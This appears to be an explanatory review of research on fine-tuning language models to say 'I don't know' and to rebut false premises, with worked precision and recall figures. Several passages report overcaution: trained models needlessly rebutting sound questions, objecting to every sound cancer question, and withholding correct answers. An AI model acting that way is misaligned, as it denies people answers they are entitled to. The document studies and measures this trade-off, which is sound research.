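# Teaching Language Models to Say "I Don't Know" and to Challenge False Premises with a Few Supervised Examples

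## What are the two kinds of hallucination, and what is the cheap fix meant to do?

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces as fluently and confidently as a true one. A model will often make up a birth date for an obscure person, or describe an event that never happened when a question assumes that it did. One remedy is to add training examples in which the right response is "I don't know" or a correction of the question. A few hundred such examples take little work to write. How much they help depends on why the model gave the false answer, and the AI researcher John Schulman drew a useful distinction about this in 2023.

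Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited the papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty. This matters for the remedy because a measure that counts "I don't know" and a confident falsehood as the same failure will show no improvement when a model replaces the falsehood with "I don't know".

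### Three stages of training

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Picking one, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process produces a passage.

Pretraining sets those probabilities. Developers run trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code through the model and adjust it to predict each token from the ones before. Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from this stage. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Lecture 1* of his course on model training, Lambert shows the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continuing "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*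 that a base model may respond to a question by answering it, adding more questions, or remarking that the question is important, because all of these follow questions in ordinary writing.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on example prompts, each paired with a response for the model to imitate. Another name for it is behaviour cloning. For prompts $x$ and demonstrated responses $y^\star$, the training minimises

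$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^\star)} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^\star_t \mid x,\, y^\star_{<t}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to each token of the response in turn. In words: make the demonstrated response more probable after that prompt. No term in the formula registers whether the model already held the fact that the response contains.

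In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a person or a program scores them. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For chatbots, the scorer is often a reward model, a second model that developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses. Scoring can mark the model's own answers as wrong, whereas imitation only shows it what to do.

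### Schulman's distinction and his recipe

John Schulman co-founded OpenAI and, according to Manke's introduction to an interview with him for the University of California, led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. On 19 April 2023 he gave a public lecture at Berkeley, which the university later released as the Berkeley Talks podcast episode *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he divided hallucinations roughly into two kinds.

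Some hallucinations are pattern completion, where the model gives a false answer because it continues the expected form. Schulman listed three ways this can happen: the model fails to express its uncertainty, fails to question a premise in the prompt, or continues from a mistake it made earlier. (Once a worked solution contains a wrong line, the most likely next line is one that agrees with it.) In the remaining cases, the model guesses wrong. The hardest of these are *confident errors*, false answers that the model produces with the same internal confidence as true ones.

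He therefore recommended that the fine-tuning data include examples of communicating uncertainty, challenging a premise and admitting an error, one behaviour for each form of pattern completion on the list. He argued that imitation can teach the model to do these things but not when to do them. For that he looked to reinforcement learning, which could find the boundary between questions to answer and questions to hedge. A *hedge* is any expression of doubt attached to an answer, up to and including "I don't know".

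Goldberg gives a practical reason for the order of the two steps in his write-up of the lecture. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model produces, and a model may never produce "I don't know" unless someone has first shown it how. If the phrase has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a response, a training run of a hundred thousand responses will probably never contain it, so there will be nothing to reward.

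Schulman's optimism rested on *calibration*, the agreement between how confident a model is, or says it is, and how often it is right. He explained on the podcast Talk RL that when a model gives next tokens a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. Pretraining encourages this because the prediction error grows when the probabilities are too high or too low. He limited the claim to single tokens and left open whether it applies to whole statements. Still, he inferred that the network already contains the information it needs to hedge sensibly, so fine-tuning would only have to connect that information to words.

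Even when a model is perfectly calibrated, about ten of every hundred answers it gives with 90% confidence will be false, and the confidence level doesn't distinguish them from the correct ones. The model could truthfully say it is "about 90% sure" of each answer, but training it to express doubt would not identify the errors.

A few dozen examples might be enough, judging by what Schulman told Patel in a later interview, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email when they had no means of sending one. His team wrote about 30 examples, as he recalls, in which the model explained that it lacked the ability, and mixed them with all the other training data. The correction spread to abilities that none of the examples mentioned. That is encouraging, but this was easier to teach than admitting ignorance of a fact. A chatbot without an email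 tool can never send an email, so the right response is always the same, whereas a model may know one person's birth date and not another's.

In 2023, the recipe was a hypothesis, and its claim that imitation cannot teach a model when to say "I don't know" most needs testing. Fine-tuning raises the probability of that answer after certain prompts, and the model generalises from whatever those prompts have in common. If they are all about people, for example, the model may learn to stop answering questions about people, which Goldberg calls a very weak proxy for abstaining out of ignorance. But imitation might teach the model when to abstain if the prompts have the model's own uncertainty in common.

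Goldberg went further and argued that reinforcement learning is necessary, because training a model to imitate answers to questions beyond its knowledge teaches it to make things up. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) later measured this effect in a controlled experiment. A reader commented under Goldberg's post that InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose paper Schulman had co-written, was evidence against this, because the versions trained only with supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than those that also went through reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that this was true only of the largest size. Reinforcement learning is certainly no guarantee against hallucination. Vempala argues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that scoring rewards confident guessing when it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a false answer.

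### Two questions, and why the answers look alike

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", people readily answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. Kim and colleagues use this example from psychology to illustrate similar errors in language models. Suppose a model has been fine-tuned only on questions with straightforward answers. In such data, a question that begins "How many" is nearly always followed by a number, and the number associated with animals and an ark is two. The model may still encode the fact that should block this answer, and so correctly answer "Noah" when asked "Who built the ark?" But it has learned to respond to "How many" only with a quantity. A few examples of a *rebuttal*, a response that points out the false premise instead of answering the question, would teach it another way to respond.

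A small model might have seen "Sydney" near "Australia" so often in training that, when asked "What is the capital of Australia?", it gives "Sydney" a probability of 90%. The question has no false premise to challenge. The model's probabilities also show hardly any doubt, since it gives "Paris" about 90% when asked the same question about France. Training on examples of "I don't know" could not make it hedge about Sydney without also making it hedge about Paris, unless some other internal signal separates the two. The direct fix is to teach the model that the capital of Australia is Canberra.

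The answers "Two" and "Sydney" look equally certain in the text. So does "1874" as the birth year of an obscure mayor, even if the model spread its probability over fifty different years and gave 1874 only 4%. The model must pick one token at each step, and the reader never sees the alternatives. To tell these cases apart, one has to look at the probabilities or ask the question again in a different way.

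Kim and colleagues asked two mid-sized open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, each trivia question many times, varying the wording, the instructions and the randomness of generation (five settings). If any variant produced the right answer, they classed the original error as a "semantic illusion". If none did but the model expressed doubt at least once, they classed the response as uncertainty. They counted an error as a "confabulation" only if the model never answered correctly and never expressed doubt. They ran the classification with three instructions that asked only for an answer, and then again with a fourth that also invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

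With the answer-only instructions, 36% of the wrong answers were confabulations. Adding a single invitation to express doubt cut that to 4%, and the share classed as uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Most of the errors that had looked unfixable were therefore cases where the model could express doubt but had not, which is very close to what Schulman meant by pattern completion. Two features of the design make the result look stronger than it is. The first three instructions discouraged hedging, so part of the change comes from lifting that restriction. Also, a question was reclassified if the model expressed doubt in just one variant, which doesn't show that it hedges dependably.

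The share of semantic illusions hardly changed, from 62% before the invitation to 64% after. This is weak evidence about the model's confidence, because a question counted as a semantic illusion if the model answered it correctly even once, under any variant, whether or not it also hedged. The model may have been confident in some of these errors and unsure of others. The 4% that remained after the invitation are more likely to be confident errors, and the seven detection methods that rely on measures of uncertainty missed half of them on average.

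A model can also make a confident error when it knows the right answer. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separated errors a model makes when it lacks the right answer from errors it makes despite having it, and found the second kind across models and datasets. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) isolates cases where a model knows the right answer but gives a false one with high certainty. Confidence is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a model knows the answer, and "I don't know" would be an odd response to teach a model that does know.

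### Measuring abstention

*Abstention* means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, typically by saying "I don't know". Refusing a harmful request is different, though the literature often groups the two together, as the survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, counts any response that refrains from answering directly, so it scores a rebuttal of a false premise as a successful abstention. *Over-abstention* means saying "I don't know" to a question that the model could have answered correctly.

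Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It could answer 60 of them correctly and would get the other 40 wrong if it tried. After some training in abstention it does this:

| | Questions it could answer correctly (60) | Questions it could not (40) |
|---|---|---|
| It answers | 54 correct answers | 16 false answers |
| It says "I don't know" | 6 needless abstentions | 24 right abstentions |

The *recall* of abstention is the share of cases calling for "I don't know" in which the model said it:

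$$\text{recall} = \frac{24}{24 + 16} = 60\%$$

The *precision* of abstention is the share of its "I don't know" responses that were warranted:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{24}{24 + 6} = 80\%$$

Precision and recall need to be read together, because a model that says "I don't know" to everything has 100% recall and 40% precision but is useless. The over-abstention rate shows the drawback more directly, with the model needlessly abstaining on 6 of 60 answerable questions, or 10%. Before the training, a user would have received 60 correct and 40 false answers. Now the model answers 70 questions and gets 54 of them (77%) right, so the user loses six correct answers and avoids 24 false ones. That is probably a good tradeoff for medical questions, but it is a bad one for a pub quiz with no penalty for guessing.

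Published figures need some care because papers name these measures differently. Wen and colleagues use "abstention rate" for the share of all questions on which a model abstains, which is 30% in the table. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same term for recall as the table defines it, which is 60%. Kirichenko and colleagues report mainly recall because they found precision generally high in the models they tested. Reporting mainly recall is reasonable for comparing finished models, but it would hide the main drawback of fine-tuning a model to abstain.

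The line between the two columns is also less firm than it looks in the table. If nobody could answer a question, such as how many eyes the sun has, researchers can tell from the question alone which column it belongs in. If the problem is that a particular model doesn't know the answer, they have to test that model first, and the result depends on how they word the question. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, many of the wrong answers became right under some rewording. Hedges that fall short of "I don't know" fit neither row well. "I'm not sure, but possibly 1874" gives an answer while admitting uncertainty. The better test for such responses is calibration, which means, for example, that about 60% of the answers a model labels 60% likely should be true.

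## How far do a few hundred examples of challenging false premises go?

Schulman's recipe is easiest to test on false premises, because every model should challenge the premise of "How many eyes does the sun have?", whatever else it knows. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reported such a test about three months after his lecture. Its models are long out of date, but it measured how the training affected answers to ordinary questions as well as trick questions, which many later studies did not do.

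### What the models knew about tigers

Hu and colleagues first asked five models, "Are tigers' eggs bigger than chicken's eggs?" GPT-3, OPT and MACAW said yes, Bloom said tigers' eggs were smaller, and Jurassic-1 said the two were the same size. When asked "Do tigers lay eggs?", four of the five said no. All five also accepted the premise of a question about which Chinese classic they liked best, *Faustus* or *Hamlet*, though each correctly denied that the two works were Chinese when asked directly.

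The researchers concluded that the models had the relevant knowledge but weren't using it. People rarely write questions with absurd premises, so training data contains few of them, and a model treats them like any other question.

Hu and colleagues write that every model answered the direct questions correctly, but in the pilot MACAW answered "Yes" when asked whether tigers lay eggs, and three of the five models said that Thomas Edison had developed software. MACAW may have lacked the fact about tigers, or it may have tended to answer yes. A few examples of rebuttal could correct that tendency but could not supply a missing fact. Which explanation is right matters because MACAW also did best in the training experiments.

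### Pairs of questions

The training data came from FalseQA, a set of 2,365 questions with false premises written by twenty annotators. Some questions assume that something has a property it lacks ("How long has the Sun been transparent?"). Others assume an event that never happened ("When did Zuckerberg start Google?") or ask for an item beyond the end of a list ("What is the 50th largest province in China?"). The annotators also explained what was wrong with each question, and simply denying the premise did not count as an explanation.

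They then edited every question as little as possible to make its premise true. "List a software that is developed by Edison" became "List a software that is developed by Bill Gates". The edited questions are useful because questions invented to be absurd tend to sound odd, and a model trained on them alone could learn to object to anything odd, or to everything. The Edison and Gates questions have the same form and nearly the same words, so a model needs some information about Edison and Gates to treat the two questions differently.

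The researchers used 1,187 pairs for training and held back 687 for the final test. They taught the models to begin each response with a verdict, either "tricky question" or "true question", and then to give the explanation or the answer. In ordinary fine-tuning, a two-word verdict counts for little beside the dozen words that follow it, so they added a second term that measured the error on the verdict alone:

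$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{response}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}}$$

The 11-billion-parameter version of MACAW had already been fine-tuned on ordinary questions. Before the new training, it objected to only 8.7% of the false premises, an estimate from 100 pairs that the researchers read by hand. With 32 training pairs, it caught 49% on average, but the result varied widely between three runs. With 256 pairs it caught 81.3%, and with all 1,187 it caught 88.8%, so most of the gain came from the first 256 pairs.

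Larger models were better at telling tricky questions from true ones. When the researchers trained models only to sort questions into these two groups, an OPT model with 350 million parameters reached 65% accuracy and the largest MACAW reached 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. This fits the idea that the training draws on facts the model already has, since larger models generally hold more of them.

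### The cost, and a partial remedy

Training on the 256 pairs made MACAW much worse at answering ordinary questions. Hu and colleagues tested the models on ARC-DA, a set of ordinary school science questions. Before the training, MACAW called none of them tricky, but afterwards it wrongly called 23.9% of them tricky. Its F1 score, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer, fell from 55.0 to 23.9 out of 100. (The two 23.9 figures match by coincidence.) Wrong rebuttals explain only part of this drop, because losing about a quarter of the answers outright would lower the score to roughly 42. The remaining answers must have got worse too. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erodes skills that the model had before.

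The remedy was to train the model on a batch of ordinary questions from ARC-DA for every batch of FalseQA examples. This took only 20 different ARC-DA questions alongside the 256 pairs, and 80 alongside the full set, repeated many times.

| Training of MACAW (11 billion parameters) | False premises caught | Ordinary questions wrongly rebutted | Answer quality (F1) | True twins wrongly rebutted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
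| None | 8.7% | 0.0% | 55.0 | 1% |
| 256 pairs | 81.3% | 23.9% | 23.9 | 23% |
| 256 pairs and ordinary questions | 72.1% | 1.8% | 30.4 | 16% |
| 1,187 pairs | 88.8% | 12.6% | 32.3 | 15% |
| 1,187 pairs and ordinary questions | 85.6% | 1.4% | 49.1 | 12% |

With 256 pairs, mixing nearly eliminated the wrong rebuttals but left the answers poor. Only the full set with mixing restored most of the lost answer quality.

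The last column does not appear in the paper, but it follows from the published figures. Half of the test questions are true twins, so accuracy $A$ is the average of the recall $R$ and the share of twins that the model accepts. The share of twins that it wrongly rebuts is therefore

$$f_{\text{twin}} = 1 + R - 2A$$

With 256 pairs, for example, accuracy was 79.2%, which gives $1 + 0.813 - 1.584 = 0.229$, or about 23%.

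The remedy looks much weaker in this column. Mixing cut wrong rebuttals of school science questions from 23.9% to 1.8%, but wrong rebuttals of the twins fell only from 23% to 16%. The ordinary questions in training came from the same collection as those in the test, so the model could have learned to recognize school science questions and not rebut them, without getting much better at checking premises. The 1.8% is probably a best case, and a user whose questions look more like the twins would get far more needless objections.

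Hu and colleagues were also too generous about the remaining errors. They thought the ordinary questions that the model still rebutted after mixing were reasonable to rebut. But one was "Which planet is fourth from the Sun in our solar system?", and the model objected that the fourth planet is the Moon.

They also tried prompting a version of GPT-3 without any further training. With only an instruction to flag nonsense and trick questions, it flagged 98.5% of the false premises, but its accuracy of 53% implies that it also flagged about 92% of the true twins. Adding two pairs of examples to the prompt reduced the share of true twins it flagged to about 38%, while it still flagged 88% of the false premises. The examples mainly taught this model when not to object. This is some evidence against Schulman's view that examples can show a model how to object but not when, although prompting with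 examples differs from fine-tuning on them.

### How often do people ask such questions?

Half of the questions in the FalseQA test have a false premise. In ordinary use the share is much lower, and this changes what the error rates mean. If a fraction $p$ of questions have a false premise, and the model catches a fraction $r$ of those and wrongly rebuts a fraction $f$ of the rest, then the share of its rebuttals that are right is

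$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 1,000 questions have a false premise. The model trained on 256 pairs alone would catch about 8 of them and wrongly rebut about 237 of the other 990, so 3% of its objections would be right. With ordinary questions mixed into its training data, it would catch about 7 and wrongly rebut about 18, so 29% of its objections would be right.

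One in a hundred may be too low. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and found a false premise in about 13%. The sample is small, and the share is probably higher in fields such as medicine, where people often know little about what they are asking.

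| Share of false premises | Training | Caught, per 1,000 questions | Wrongly rebutted, per 1,000 questions | Rebuttals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (illustrative) | 256 pairs | 8 of 10 | 237 of 990 | 3% |
| 1% (illustrative) | 256 pairs and ordinary questions | 7 of 10 | 18 of 990 | 29% |
| 13% (WildChat sample) | 256 pairs | 106 of 130 | 208 of 870 | 34% |
| 13% (WildChat sample) | 256 pairs and ordinary questions | 94 of 130 | 16 of 870 | 86% |

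The 86% is high because it assumes the low error rate for school science questions. If the model instead wrongly rebutted 16% of sound questions, as it did with the twins, it would make about 142 needless objections per 1,000 questions, and only 40% of its rebuttals would be right. The training's value depends heavily on how often the model rebuts sound questions, which is the harder rate to measure because it varies with the kind of question.

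### Was the knowledge really there?

The 256 pairs can't have taught MACAW the many separate facts that the test questions depend on, so it must have had most of them already. After training, it replied that chickens lay eggs and tigers don't, and it correctly answered the direct question, which it had previously got wrong. A new habit of saying no could explain this example but not MACAW's 79% score on the pairs, since a model that said no to everything would score only 50%. This is good evidence for the pattern-completion account, at least for false premises that are obvious to a person, which the annotators were instructed to write.

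Stronger evidence came from a study that checked a model's knowledge fact by fact. Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, took facts about films and prizes from the database Wikidata and asked Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, about each one directly. They kept only the facts that it got right, so its 100% score on the direct questions is there by construction. Then they changed a detail and wrote questions that took the wrong version for granted, such as one about the Nobel Prize in Physics that Einstein won in 1920. (It was the 1921 prize.)

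On 4,004 such questions about films, the model scored an average of 24.3% across four ways of wording the question, with scores ranging from 0.8% to 52%. An answer counted as correct only if it named the true detail, so saying that Einstein did not win the 1920 prize would have failed unless the model also mentioned 1921. Even with the most favourable wording, the model failed to give about half of the details it knew.

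Yuan and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the model. Language models of this type pass information between tokens through attention heads, small components that each draw on certain earlier tokens when processing the current one. To measure how much each head contributed to the error, the researchers

1. ran the model on the question and saved the output of every head;
2. ran it again with the false detail replaced by a meaningless placeholder such as "XX";
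3. repeated the first run with a single head's output swapped for its output from the second run, and all the others held fixed.

The influence of the head is the change in the model's score for the true answer $O$:

$$E_{\text{head}} = P'(O) - P(O)$$

where $P$ is the score in the first run and $P'$ the score after the swap. If the true answer becomes more likely when one head no longer registers the false detail, that head was helping to suppress it.

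A few heads, mostly in the model's early layers, had far more influence than the rest. The two shown in the paper attended mainly to the tokens right around them and gave little weight to the connection to the subject of the question. Silencing 15 heads, about 1% of the total, at the position of the false detail raised the score from 24.3% to 59.0%, while silencing randomly chosen heads made no difference. This involved no training, so the model must already have contained the facts that reappeared.

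It is less useful as a remedy, because you have to know which words in the question are false before you can silence anything at those words. When Wang and colleagues disabled the published heads in newer open models, the models' answers to questions with false premises about cancer barely changed, perhaps only because the relevant heads are in different places in different models.

Yuan and colleagues also report that the model was noticeably less certain when it fell for a false premise. Their best measure of uncertainty predicted these errors with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this measure groups the model's sampled answers by whether they are correct, so it already contains much of the information it is supposed to predict. The two measures without this information did much worse.

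### Premises that take an expert

A model can only use knowledge it has. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and found false premises in 25% of them. One person asked how power plants store current, but they don't; operators continually match supply to demand. Another asked what uses up the missing 70 gigabytes on a one-terabyte hard disk. Nothing does; the gap comes from two ways of counting bytes. The people asking believed these premises, and most readers would too. The annotators labeled the questions using the most upvoted reply, which often came from someone with expertise.

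Yu and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on about 3,500 questions to detect the false premises. They scored it by macro-F1, which balances performance on questions with and without a false premise. Always answering "no false premise" scores 43. The trained model reached 67 from the question alone. Adding passages from Wikipedia did not help, mostly because the search failed to find the relevant evidence, but adding the expert's reply raised the score to 76. So even with thousands of training examples, the model still lacked information it needed.

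People also found the task hard. They scored 71 when they could search the web and 85 when they could read the expert's reply. Nearly half of their errors without the reply came from ambiguous wording or from disagreement over whether a minor mistake in the question needed correcting. Perfect training data may not exist for questions like these.

Training on the CREPE questions also failed to help Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model much more capable than RoBERTa, when Wang and colleagues repeated the FalseQA recipe on it. The model clearly corrected 24% of the false premises before training and 19% after it, and it still answered more than nine in ten of the sound questions normally. RoBERTa knows far less than a modern model, so its result alone might not show much about what fine-tuning can do now.

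### The recipe on newer models

FalseQA's questions are no longer much of a challenge. Hu and colleagues noted in 2023 that ChatGPT handled them well, and *MultiHoax* (2025) introduced subtler questions because newer models found the obvious ones easy. But models still accept false claims that they can correct when asked neutrally. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS 20B, running without reasoning, handled 72.7% of false claims correctly when the question was neutral and only 15.5% when it firmly presupposed the claim. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) describes a similar problem with everyday tasks, such as a request that falsely calls Elon Musk Stanford's president and asks for a summary of his educational philosophy. The problem also varies between products. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that one model running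 on users' own devices made up answers to 69% of questions with false premises, far more than similar small models did.

Training can still produce large gains. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) used it to make models that handle both images and text better at recognizing false premises. But the recent experiments that also tested questions with valid premises show that the training easily goes wrong.

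Wang and colleagues' clearest case used Cancer-Myth, a set of physician-checked questions built around common myths about cancer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 383 of its false-premise questions. The set had no reference answers for its sound questions, so the examples of normal answering came from ARC-DA, a set of school science questions. After training, the model clearly corrected 89% of the false premises, up from 1%, but it also objected to all 100 sound questions about cancer. It appears to have learned the pattern in its training data, where questions about cancer always called for an objection and school science questions never did.

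The model seems to have had enough medical knowledge. An AI judge compared its corrections with the reference explanations and gave 62% of them full marks, so when the model objected to a myth, it could often explain why the myth was false. But its training examples included no questions about cancer that deserved a plain answer. Hu and colleagues' twin questions would have filled that gap, and mixing in ordinary questions from another subject did not.

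Other methods had a similar trade-off. Wang and colleagues tried new prompts, as well as systems that list a question's premises and check each one, and nearly every method that caught more false premises also rejected more true ones. This was mainly due to the checking step. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, working from memory, rejected 93% of the false premises about cancer but accepted only 33% of the true ones. When Wang and colleagues weighted the results by their estimate that 13% of questions have a false premise, simply answering the question scored best. That calculation gives equal weight to rejecting a true premise and missing a false one, which is reasonable for trivia but hard to defend for someone deciding on cancer treatment.

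In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues, including Schulman (2026), found the same fault in a general-purpose chatbot and showed how to reduce it. They studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all of its fine-tuning data, about 940,000 examples. About 250 of these teach the model to reject false claims about inventions, as in "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The finished model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, although he did. The examples made up less than 0.03% of the data, yet they were enough to teach the model to reject claims about inventions. They were too one-sided to teach it to reject only the false ones.

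To confirm the cause, Murray and colleagues varied the number of these rejections in the training data, and the number of questions about real inventions with normal answers. Models trained with fewer rejections or more real inventions were less likely to deny true facts. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

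## Does it matter which questions are answered "I don't know" in training?

Unlike false premises, the questions a model can't answer differ from model to model, so no fixed list of "I don't know" examples suits them all. Schulman expected imitation to fail here. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, first released in March 2024, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of one model on the same questions and varied only which questions had "I don't know" as the response. When those were questions the model couldn't answer, imitation did teach it when to abstain.

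### Moving the labels around

Kang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia with short answers. Before fine-tuning, they showed the model a few sample questions with answers, then sampled 12 responses to each trivia question. The number of wrong responses was the question's unfamiliarity score, and a question with a score above six counted as unfamiliar.

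They then fine-tuned three copies of the model:

- The true-answer copy saw the correct answer to every question, familiar or not.
- The matched copy saw "I don't know" after the unfamiliar questions and the correct answer after the rest.
- The random copy saw "I don't know" as often as the matched copy did, but after questions picked at random.

The test used new TriviaQA questions, sorted by unfamiliarity score. The true-answer and matched copies both got most of the familiar questions right. As the questions became less familiar, the true-answer copy gave more false answers, while the matched copy answered "I don't know" more often. The random copy abstained at about the same rate whether or not it could answer correctly.

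The matched and random copies were trained on "I don't know" equally often, so the number of examples cannot explain the difference. Repeating the experiment with Mistral 7B, another small open model, gave the same pattern.

A second experiment used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. A question counted as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. One version of the training data spread the responses evenly over the four letters. The other did the same for familiar questions, but its responses to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the probabilities from the model trained on the first version approached 25% for each letter. Those from the model trained on the second version approached 50% each for B and C, even when the right answer was A or D.

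This experiment is especially informative because nobody would want a model that habitually guesses B or C. The model learned to answer unfamiliar questions with whatever responses had been paired with them in training, and "I don't know" is just one response that can be used this way.

### The best guess without looking at the question

Kang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning can easily make a model give the right answer when it already knows the fact, because this takes only a small adjustment. Otherwise the model can only memorise the answer, which is slow. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* reports experiments in which a model took substantially longer to fit facts it did not know than facts it did.

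There is a quicker way to reduce the error on unfamiliar questions, which is to give the same spread of responses to all of them. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess". If $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training error, the best blind guess is

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, y_i)$$

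where $y_i$ is the response in example $i$. The question itself appears nowhere in the formula, so the guess depends only on the responses.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the cross-entropy error, which is $-\log P(y_i)$ for each example. Let $q(y)$ be the share of unfamiliar examples that have the response $y$. The average error is then

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log P(y) \;=\; -\sum_y q(y)\log q(y) \;+\; \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{P(y)}$$

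The first term on the right depends only on the data, so the model can't change it. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $P = q$. The best blind guess is therefore the average of the responses in the unfamiliar examples.

If half the responses are B and half are C, for instance, giving each of those letters 50% produces an average error of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Spreading the probability evenly over all four letters produces $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Putting all of it on B makes the error infinite, because the model then gives zero probability to C, the response in half the examples.

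The same result explains how the three copies of Llama behave. In the matched data, every unfamiliar question has the same response, so saying "I don't know" to all of them brings the error on those examples to zero. In the true-answer data, the average response is spread thinly over thousands of names, dates and places, so drawing from it produces a made-up answer. In the random data, "I don't know" is equally common after familiar and unfamiliar questions, so training doesn't teach the model to treat them differently.

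The derivation assumes that the model can tell unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. It doesn't show that it can, or how. The algebra works for any group of questions that the model treats alike: if $g$ is a feature that the model detects, the best response given only $g$ is the average response among training examples with that feature,

$$P(y \mid g) = q(y \mid g)$$

If $g$ is the model's own lack of an answer, the model learns to abstain when it doesn't know, but if $g$ is the topic, it learns to abstain more on some topics than on others. Both behaviors lower the training error.

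The idea of a blind guess came from earlier work on ordinary neural networks. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then gave them inputs that differed more and more from the training data. The predictions tended to drift towards the best constant prediction, the one that would do best on the training data if the network ignored its input. In two small image models, unusual inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on constants that training had set near the average response. Exceptions included images deliberately altered to fool the network.

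Those networks had no pretraining and drifted towards the average of all their training data, whereas a language model drifts towards only the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. In an earlier version of their paper, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) attributed this to the knowledge a language model already has before fine-tuning. They found the same drift in reinforcement learning, where the reward determines the best blind guess. But they looked only at the language models' outputs, so we don't know whether weak internal signals also cause the drift in language models.

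### A thousand questions

An idealised case shows how much it matters which questions are labelled "I don't know". Suppose a model can correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions, and 400 of the questions in its training data were labelled "I don't know". Suppose it also learns the averages perfectly and is then given 1,000 new questions with the same mix.

| Training responses | Right answers | Needless abstentions | Right abstentions | Inventions |
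|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers only | 600 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| "I don't know" on the unknown questions | 600 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| "I don't know" on random questions | 360 | 240 | 160 | 240 |

When the "I don't know" labels are assigned at random, the model abstains on 40% of all questions. It withholds 240 of the 600 right answers and 160 of the 400 invented ones. Of the 600 answers it still gives, 360 are right. That is 60%, the same as for a model that never learned to abstain. The user gets fewer answers, and they are no more reliable.

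The last row applies only if the model samples its responses according to their probabilities, as in Kang and colleagues' test. Many systems instead pick the most probable token at each step. On a known question, the right answer, at 60%, would then beat "I don't know", at 40%. On an unknown question, the other 60% would be split among many possible answers, so "I don't know" would usually win. In this idealised case, even random labels would lead to nearly perfect abstention. A real model would do worse, because some of its wrong guesses have a probability well above 40%. Still, the random copy may have held more information about which questions it couldn't answer than its sampled answers showed.

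Some real questions also fall between known and unknown. Kang and colleagues' rule assigned "I don't know" to a question that the model got right five times out of 12, and the true answer to one that it got right six times. The labels therefore include some needless abstentions. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions better than these partly known ones.

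The score also doesn't reflect how the wrong answers are distributed. Twelve wrong answers to a question could be twelve different years, which would suggest that the model is guessing, or they could be "Sydney" twelve times. Both questions would get "I don't know" in training, but only the first shows an obvious sign of doubt. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples* doesn't report the two kinds of error separately, and *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that abstention learned on one kind of error carried over poorly to another.

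### Results from other models

The thousand-question example suggests a simple check for studies without a random-label control. The accuracy of the remaining answers should rise if the model abstains on questions it can't answer correctly, and stay the same if it abstains at random.

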